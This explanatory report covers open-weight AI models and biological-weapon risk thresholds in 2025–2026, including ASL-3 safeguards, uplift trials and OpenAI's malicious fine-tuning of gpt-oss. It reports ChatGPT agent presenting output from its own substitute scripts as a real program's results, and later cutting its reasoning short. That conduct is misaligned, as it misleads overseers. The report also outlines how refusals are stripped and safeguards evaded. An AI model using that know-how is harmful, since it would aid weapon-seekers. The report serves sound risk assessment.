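# Open-weight models near the risk thresholds that closed developers flagged, 2025–2026

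## Open weights, capability thresholds and biological uplift

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change it. Users of a closed model reach it through an app or a programming interface, and it runs on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Most of the concern about open-weight models and biological weapons arises because developers lack this control over copies that other people run. In 2025 several closed developers, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), put some of their models under heightened biological safeguards. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of capable general-purpose models, which people can run without any such safeguards.

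### What publication allows

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A modern language model has billions of them, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 500 gigabytes, which is too much for a home computer's memory but manageable on a rented large server.

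People often call such releases "open source", which overstates what they contain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. For misuse, the weights matter most, because they are enough to run the model and to train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, costs very little compared with the original run. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer has few ways to enforce it.

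The same freedom explains why many researchers and companies want open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records on site, a small team can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and safety researchers can study a model's internals as well as its outputs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces both the benefits and the risks of open weights to wider access, easier customisation, local use, and the developer's inability to monitor or withdraw the model after release.

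A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can remove a file, which will stop many casual users, but people who already have copies can keep using them. A developer can also issue a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

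### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers of closed models build safeguards into both the model's weights and the server that runs it. During training, they teach the model to decline dangerous requests, a tendency called refusal that becomes part of the weights. On the server, a separate program called a classifier screens each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Staff also look for patterns of misuse, and the company can close accounts. Anthropic has banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

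Safeguards that run on a developer's servers don't apply to a person who has downloaded the weights. A developer can publish a classifier along with the model, but Casper and colleagues call such external filters trivial to disable. The developer also can't see how the model is used on a private machine or cut off a user by closing an account. Businesses that host open models for paying customers can still screen traffic, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but users can avoid the screening by going elsewhere.

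An open model still refuses some requests after it is downloaded, which may be enough to stop a casual user. A determined user can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance or use "abliteration", a technique that removes the refusing behaviour. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the work onerous. Closed models have a weaker version of the same problem. Users can get around their refusals with carefully built prompts, and some developers sell access to fine-tuning, but the developer can still step in.

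Some developers act earlier, by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. An attacker then has less dangerous knowledge to extract from the model, and has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Filtering has the best prospects of all these measures once the weights are published, but its results have been uneven. Casper and colleagues cite teams that substantially reduced a model's knowledge of risky biology this way, and another team that found its filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

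### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance, with a promise of stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied its thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the relevant one here is ASL-3. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, with an alert meant to go off before a model reaches one.

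A developer tests a model before release and then judges whether it has reached the threshold. This takes judgement because nobody can lawfully or ethically test whether a person with the model could make a weapon, so the evidence is indirect. If the model fails at tasks much easier than the real one, the developer can rule the threshold out. If there is good evidence that people can do the dangerous work with the model's help, the threshold has been reached. There is a wide range between these cases, where the model passes tests that its predecessors failed, so those tests no longer clear it, but no test shows that a novice would actually succeed. The developer then says that it cannot rule the threshold out, and may apply stronger safeguards as a precaution.

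So a developer may place a model under heightened safeguards without having shown that it is dangerous. If an open-weight model matches that model on the same tests, the same doubt remains about whether the open-weight model is dangerous.

Showing that a model falls below a risk threshold has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so an evaluator could miss a capability. A serious assessment of an open-weight model also has to test altered versions, because a clean result for the released model is weak evidence of what it can do after a hostile user fine-tunes it.

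Reflection AI, which publishes its weights, uses a relative threshold instead of a fixed one. It reserves the rating "Limited" for models that do not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Under that wording, a new model can be more capable than last year's and keep the same rating if competing models have also improved.

### Uplift, marginal risk and lag

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet alone. If 20 of 100 people complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. The comparison matters because much of the relevant information is already public. A model adds little by reciting a textbook to someone who can find it, but may add a lot by working out why an experiment failed.

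The effect of a model's help depends heavily on who receives it. Novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that normally comes only from laboratory experience, and they also have to obtain equipment and regulated materials. Experts already have the skill, so a model mostly saves them time or supplies knowledge from a neighbouring field. Novices are a concern because there are far more of them, while experts are a concern because they start much closer to success. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over which group gains more.

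The other distinction is between known and novel biological agents (pathogens or toxins). Known agents have a scientific literature, which a would-be attacker needs help following and combining. Novel agents are designed or substantially altered, and making them requires original research. Anthropic's 2026 thresholds follow this division, with CB-1 covering help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 covering help with novel ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) explain in *BioTIER* that CB-2 concerns the uplift of experts, while the safeguards below it address people with basic technical backgrounds. Evidence about one threshold does not transfer to the other, because a model might coach a beginner through a standard protocol and still be useless to a research virologist.

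Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing tools, including closed models and web search. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can still greatly increase the total risk.

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Its length depends on how capability is measured, and a short lag in general ability does not prove that the lag in biology is equally short.

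### Three kinds of biological test

Question sets are the cheapest and most common kind of test. The most relevant one here is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory methods in virology and the troubleshooting of experiments. It includes methods that can be used for both medicine and misuse, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 depend on images and 107 are text only, so a score on the text questions does not represent performance on the whole test.

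In the format that Reflection AI used, each question presents four to ten statements, and the model has to select the correct ones. An answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024. Human experts scored 21.1 percent on the text-only part, which is usually used to evaluate models. The strict scoring is probably part of the reason this figure looks low for specialists.

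A high score shows that a model has specialised knowledge that is hard to look up, but not that the model would give that knowledge to an attacker or that a person who followed its advice would get an experiment to work. The score will be too high if test questions have leaked into the training data. Reflection AI's scoring also counts refusals as errors, so a model that declines to answer may have more knowledge than its score suggests, and with open weights somebody can remove the refusals.

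Some newer tests have models carry out tasks on a computer instead of answering questions. In one task from ABC-Bench, a set of biological exercises for AI agents, the model has to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could reassemble, and a program checks the design. This is closer to practice, but a design that passes the check might still fail in the laboratory.

Studies with human participants measure uplift directly. Researchers typically give one group a model and internet access and another group internet access alone, set both the same task, and compare the results. The task is a harmless substitute, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because treaties, national laws and prudence rule out work on actual weapons. Only this kind of study can show whether a model's knowledge helps people succeed at a task, and any conclusion about weapons still has to be inferred from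 the substitute.

These studies are also slow and expensive, and newer models may overtake the ones tested before the results appear. Small groups make it easy to miss a real effect. Marshall and colleagues point out that a study also loses much of its statistical power when many participants in both groups fail to finish the whole procedure. A result of "no significant difference" can then mean either that the model did not help or that the task was too hard for the study to detect a benefit.

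Refusal tests measure what a model will answer. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them, which range from dual-use research to the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some resemble prompts it should refuse. Without these harmless prompts, a model that refused all biology questions would get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses prompts in groups of three, which keep the same task and framing and change only the biological target, from benign to borderline to dual-use. If a model refuses one prompt in a group and answers another, the target must account for the difference.

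BioTIER's graders record whether an answer contains the substance of what the user requested, not whether it is correct or complete, so a weak model that gives wrong instructions counts as having answered. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the results as a limit on the information people could get from a model, and make no claim about uplift. Comparisons between open and closed models also need care because the graders count a block by the developer's server as a refusal. A closed model's score can therefore reflect its classifiers as well as its training. An open model's score, when the model is run on its own, reflects only its training and no longer applies once someone changes the weights.

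## The biological safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and others switched on in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model. In July OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code on its own, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and both described their decisions as precautionary. They published their reasons in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

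### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 threshold

The ASL-3 threshold covers models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. The company concentrated on biology, where it saw the largest possible consequences, and compared what people could do with the model's help to what they could do with the tools of 2023. Unlike Reflection AI's comparison with current open-weight models, this baseline does not change as other models improve.

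Most of Anthropic's tests could show that a model was below the threshold, but not that it had reached it. The test that came closest to measuring uplift was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The participants, hired through two outside firms, were split into groups of eight to ten. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

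The internet-only group averaged 25 percent, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Uplift, the ratio of a group's score to the internet-only group's score, was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk.

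Opus 4 therefore scored below the lower line, but Anthropic still declined to clear it. The margin was thin for such small groups, whose average scores had errors of 11 to 13 points. If the internet-only group had scored 22 percent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have crossed the line. The trial could strengthen or weaken Anthropic's doubts, but it could not have shown the uplift that the company considered clearly dangerous. Once the internet-only group had scored 25 percent, even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much, which was below the upper line.

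Every participant, including those with Opus 4, also made critical errors. A written plan does not test laboratory skill, access to materials or persistence after failures, so Anthropic called such trials much weaker evidence than a real-world scenario would provide.

For several tests Anthropic published both the line it had set and the two models' results:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
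|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift over internet alone | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

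The long virology tasks gave Anthropic the most cause for concern. In each, a model works as an agent with tools to design molecular sequences and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one task, although the scores reflect five attempts rather than a typical single one. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation, and the company cleared it based on its other results.

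Other tests suggested less risk or were no longer informative. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. In an exercise on DNA synthesis, no model could design fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past DNA suppliers' screening. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4 beat the experts' average of 22.1 percent, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3. Beating the experts on that test therefore no longer showed that a model needed the new safeguards.

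Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They reported that Opus 4 posed substantially higher risk at some stages of developing a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers found that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

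Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the next level, ASL-4, but not ASL-3. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards before it knew more because it wanted them to be working by the time a model definitely needed them, and because it expected to find faults that only real use would reveal. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, it added that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 fell below the threshold.

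### What ASL-3 added

The main addition was a set of classifiers that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and plainly acceptable requests. At first they blocked only material about biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably defeat a system's safeguards across many questions. It made no special effort to block single facts that anyone can look up, because the experts it consulted thought an attacker would need help with a long series of steps.

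A second set of classifiers examines conversations after the answers have been sent. In its plan for the safeguards, Anthropic described these as more powerful than the ones that run live. They have more time to work but cannot block an answer. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who find universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to search public forums and black markets for them. When a new jailbreak turns up, the company generates many variations of it and retrains the classifiers on them, which it expects to take days to weeks.

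Some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic exempts organisations from particular blocks after checking that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed its rules. It still monitors them and can turn the blocks back on.

The other half of ASL-3 protects the weights from theft. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that employees need a second person's approval to access the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The files are so large that copying them at the limited speed would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The measures aim to stop criminal groups, terrorists and ordinary insiders. Anthropic did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted it.

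A thief who had a model's weights could run it without classifiers or monitoring, as anyone can with published weights. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its policy that releasing a model's weights might make it "difficult or impossible" to pass the tests that ASL-3 requires. The developer of an open-weight model that reached the threshold would thus have no evident way to meet the deployment half of the standard.

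### ChatGPT agent and the High level

OpenAI's High threshold targets nearly the same risk as ASL-3. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". It switched on the safeguards because its previous models were already close to High and the agent was slightly more capable. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if no single improvement looked decisive.

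The agent improved only slightly on earlier models in the question sets. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions it did no better than they did, and every model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 percent. Another test used 108 laboratory protocols with serious errors deliberately added. The agent scored highest of OpenAI's models at explaining how to fix the errors, but below the median expert's 42 percent. On questions about tacit knowledge, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63 percent, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.

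The agent's ability to search the web made a clearer difference. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required finding and combining publications. It answered four correctly, while o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, had averaged 1.5. It also got nearly perfect results in a DNA design exercise. But when it failed to install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Partway through SecureBio's work, the agent also began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through a long search, and it then did worse than o3 on two of the question sets.

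OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of one to ten. They expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to gain the most, since these people already had laboratory experience and could judge the answers. They thought inexperienced users would still lack practical skills, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set even a partly experienced person back by months. These are expert opinions rather than measurements of uplift, and the groups expected to gain the most are not the novices that OpenAI's definition refers to.

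OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed instructions on dual-use biology, which could be used for medicine or harm. On the server, a fast classifier flags biology-related content, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. The two cover all of the agent's traffic, including its requests to other tools. OpenAI also looks for suspicious accounts, bans users and can notify the police in extreme cases. It announced a programme that would give vetted institutions fuller answers on dual-use questions.

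OpenAI published separate figures for each layer of its safeguards. Specialists with doctorates wrote prompts designed to get forbidden material out of the model. Training alone produced safe responses to 87.9 percent of these, which left about one in eight for the safeguards on the server to catch. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous exchanges in a deliberately difficult set, and about a third of its alarms were false. Each layer missed some cases, and OpenAI relied on the combination, but only the training would have remained if the weights had been published.

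OpenAI applied the same safeguards to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of its next flagship, and gave the same reason in nearly the same words in the *GPT-5* system card.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI, the developer of Grok, published less evidence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared what seven developers had reported by July 2025. Only Anthropic had reported a trial in which people attempted a task with and without a model. The institute found none from Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, OpenAI, or the open-weight developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

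The institute compared only trials with people, so a company with a blank entry may still have run other biology tests. But nobody outside Google DeepMind or xAI could compare a measured uplift for those companies' models with Anthropic's 2.53 times. Opus 4 cannot be compared with open-weight models on this measure either, because there is no equivalent open-weight result to the one that weighed heavily in Anthropic's decision. Those comparisons have to rely on question sets and computer exercises.

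### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its biological and chemical thresholds are now CB-1, for help with non-novel weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. According to the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model is over CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 is closer to the 2025 threshold, since both concern existing weapons and people who are not specialists. The significance of a report that an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one therefore depends on which closed model it matched. Matching Opus 4 would place the open model in the same range of uncertainty that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3. It would be very little evidence about CB-2, which Anthropic's much stronger 2026 model had not reached.

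OpenAI has kept the High level and has begun to give different users different answers. It has a line of models for biology and drug development called GPT-Rosalind. In the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, OpenAI limited access to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with good security. By September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*.

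OpenAI released the newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October 2026 with the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Infobae (2026) reported that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and had no further training. It differs only in the limits on its answers and in who may use it. OpenAI rates it High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, and says that it still refuses to help with biological weapons.

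On a set of questions about biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 percent and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent. The two have identical weights, so the difference must come from the way OpenAI runs the model. A developer that releases the weights can no longer give vetted laboratories answers that it withholds from the public.

The same test shows how much a result can depend on how refusals are counted. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3 percent of the questions correctly when OpenAI took its most frequent answer from 32 attempts, just under the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, in case the model had refused questions it could answer, and the score rose to 85.0 percent. With this adjustment, the model passed the indicative level on three of four evaluations. For open weights, this method is more cautious than Reflection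 AI's practice of counting refusals as errors.

Customers must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, control which of their staff can use the model, and have a qualified person review its output before it informs an experiment. Government bodies apply through a separate route for approved work such as biodefence.

### What monitoring has caught

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked users for possible work on biological weapons, the misuse that these systems are meant to detect. The users were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

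OpenAI expects that a person would have to keep questioning a model for weeks or months to cause serious harm. That gives a monitor many chances to detect a pattern, even if some questions look innocent and some answers get through. The monitor can also link accounts that belong to the same person.

The disclosure is weaker evidence of how well monitoring works overall, because Anthropic can count the people it caught but not those it missed. Use that "could support" a weapon also falls well short of an attempt to build one. The users were scientists, whereas both companies had defined their 2025 thresholds around people with little training. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent did include experts who use a model to make or modify known biological agents, although its High threshold refers only to novices.

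### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own tests, decided what counted as a worrying score and made the final judgement. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, objected to this arrangement in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025), a week after the release of Opus 4. He wrote that no federal or state law required such tests and that a company which took more time over them would lose ground to less careful competitors. He praised Anthropic's documentation, but he doubted that its tests had pushed its models to their limits and thought that it had loosened its security commitments just in time to meet them.

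Outsiders cannot check some of the claims. Anthropic withholds certain biology thresholds and results because they are sensitive. A review of OpenAI's card, *ChatGPT Agent*, similarly argued that OpenAI's security standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that the company has met it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, not the quality of biology tests, but they suggest that few people inside a company have the formal job of challenging its conclusions.

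Many of the published tests have also become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had already dismissed as saturated. Anthropic meant that models had outscored human experts, whereas Epoch AI used the word for near-perfect scores. The test can still rank models against each other because their scores are not yet near perfect, but it can no longer clear a model of dangerous capability because nearly every strong model now beats the experts.

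The companies reply, first, that outsiders take part in their testing. Deloitte graded Anthropic's planning trial, and SecureBio helped to build the virology tasks and examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Anthropic shows outside partners its complete assessment, including the withheld results. By 2026 OpenAI was also letting outsiders test without its server-side protection. It switched off its biological filters for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which found the model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. Outside testing can also expose mistakes. Infobae reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on one SecureBio test from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because Astra had had web search during the test and the comparison models had not.

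Using outside specialists answers part of the objection, because they make it harder for a company to misreport a result. But the company still hires them, decides what they may see and draws the conclusion. Self-grading did not make the two decisions of 2025 lenient, since each company adopted burdensome safeguards that its evidence did not strictly require. Self-grading is a greater danger when a company clears a model, as with Claude Sonnet 4, because outsiders then have to trust the company's judgement that a middling result was low enough.

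Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) concedes much of the criticism that written tests reveal little about real weapons. The company defended the planning trial as a fair comparison with the internet, which an attacker would otherwise use. It also noted that a similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model, which suggests that newer models had changed the result.

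Anthropic had less laboratory evidence. In a 2024 pilot, eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that the need for tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier to novices than many experts assume. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to settle that question, and Anthropic was by then helping to fund a much larger laboratory trial.

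## Summer 2025: the first tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen against such thresholds

In July and August 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and OpenAI published biology tests of open-weight models. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 open and closed models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), including several from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It could not rule out that most of them had already reached a level that called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, the open-weight model it was preparing to release, and compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

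### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

Until then, developers had mostly judged open releases by how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI objected that an attacker can change the weights first and may never run the model that was tested. To simulate such an attacker, they trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology. They called this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

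OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. Their main tool was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. When they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, its refusals fell to nearly zero and it kept its general scientific ability. They also trained it on specialist biology tasks and taught it to use web search better while reasoning. OpenAI described the method only in outline and did not release the altered weights.

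Most of the gain in biology came from removing the refusals and from web search. Neither requires any knowledge of biology, so an attacker with fewer resources than the one in the study could probably achieve much of the same gain. The same effort in hacking achieved little, because gpt-oss had never refused those tests and web search rarely helped with them.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether training on less biology data had weakened gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology-related datasets it used, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The reduction had therefore given little protection, but the researchers thought this might also mean that an attacker would not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. OpenAI had separately filtered out hazardous documents,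 and the researchers acknowledged that restoring them might raise the model's abilities further than they had managed to.

### The biology results

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. It had built two of them with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, basing them on the stages of creating a biological threat.

| Test | Task | Human comparison | gpt-oss after the training |
|---|---|---|---|
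| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% (experts' consensus) | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a threat | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts; below o3; no clear difference from the three open models |
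| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below o3; clearly above the open models |

Refusals can greatly distort a score. On Gryphon Free Response, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version scored higher than the experts. Other models also refused, so OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers from them.

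The TroubleshootingBench results fit least well with the claim that gpt-oss added little. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used themselves, then described what would happen if someone carried out a step wrongly. The procedures aren't available online, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The set contains 52 protocols with three questions each, and OpenAI compared people and models on one question per protocol. On this test, the closest to everyday laboratory work, both the altered and the original gpt-oss beat the other open models, including those from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, by a statistically significant margin. The set is small, though, and on most of the other tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss.

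SecureBio ran four further tests with OpenAI:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods.
- The text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test had 101 questions at the time.
- World-class Biology has 70 open questions that only a small number of specialists could answer.

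Averaged over these tests, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, so DeepSeek's is the only Chinese model of the three in this part of the study.

### Why OpenAI judged the added risk small

OpenAI gave only its own model the special training, and the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not have the same tools either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they were therefore underestimating what those models could do at worst. They tried to gauge the effect of web search by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to run on DeepSeek R1.

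The unequal treatment makes OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss more convincing. Gpt-oss had almost every advantage and still scored only slightly higher on most tests, so its lead would probably shrink if the other models had the same training. But the study is much less informative about the Chinese models, because their scores are only lower bounds on what they could do. If they had received the same training and gained as much from it as gpt-oss did, they might also have scored close to o3.

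OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to judge whether gpt-oss reached the company's High threshold in biology. OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High, so any weaker model should be too. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from the public version through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts.

The argument that the altered gpt-oss was below o3, and o3 below High, has less room for error than it seems. The altered gpt-oss trailed o3 on three of OpenAI's own four tests, but the two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. o3 was also close to the threshold. In July OpenAI had treated the slightly stronger ChatGPT agent as High, and it left the agent out of the comparison. gpt-oss therefore stayed below High only if OpenAI was right to draw the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent, two similar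 models.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August, and in the first version of their paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to that decision. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2026), they wrote instead that the results had led them to believe the release would do limited new harm. They had said from the start that a final judgement also needed threat models and an assessment of safeguards, and that their measurements were noisy. Some margins of error were several percentage points wide, about as large as the differences between models.

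### When the accepted level rises release by release

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were out. Critics of this reasoning object that the comparison point moves, so one developer's carelessness allows the next to release a more capable model. If every developer may publish a model that scores up to four points higher than the best open model on a biology test, five releases could raise the best open score by 20 points without any of the decisions looking risky at the time.

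Wallace and colleagues themselves warned in their paper that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical capability without any one of them making a clear leap. They urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. They also thought even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

The closed models used for comparison have also improved. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question-based tests. A developer that promised in 2026 to stay below the best closed models would therefore be committing to far less than one that had promised to stay below o3.

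Defenders of marginal risk can reply that if attackers can already download DeepSeek R1 and get the same help from it, OpenAI protects nobody by withholding gpt-oss, and researchers and businesses lose a useful model. Marginal risk is the right measure of what a single decision changes, but it doesn't limit the total risk, so developers also need a ceiling that stays fixed while their competitors improve. A developer that applied both checks would not release a model above the ceiling, however little it added to the risk from existing models. OpenAI's study contained a version of both, since it compared gpt-oss with other open models and, through o3, with the High threshold.

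Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) developed this combination further in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. Under the framework, developers should compare a new model with what people can already obtain, and attack the model themselves to find out what its weights make possible. They should suspend the release if the model crosses a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome, and periodically review whether the accumulated effect of many releases calls for a different threshold.

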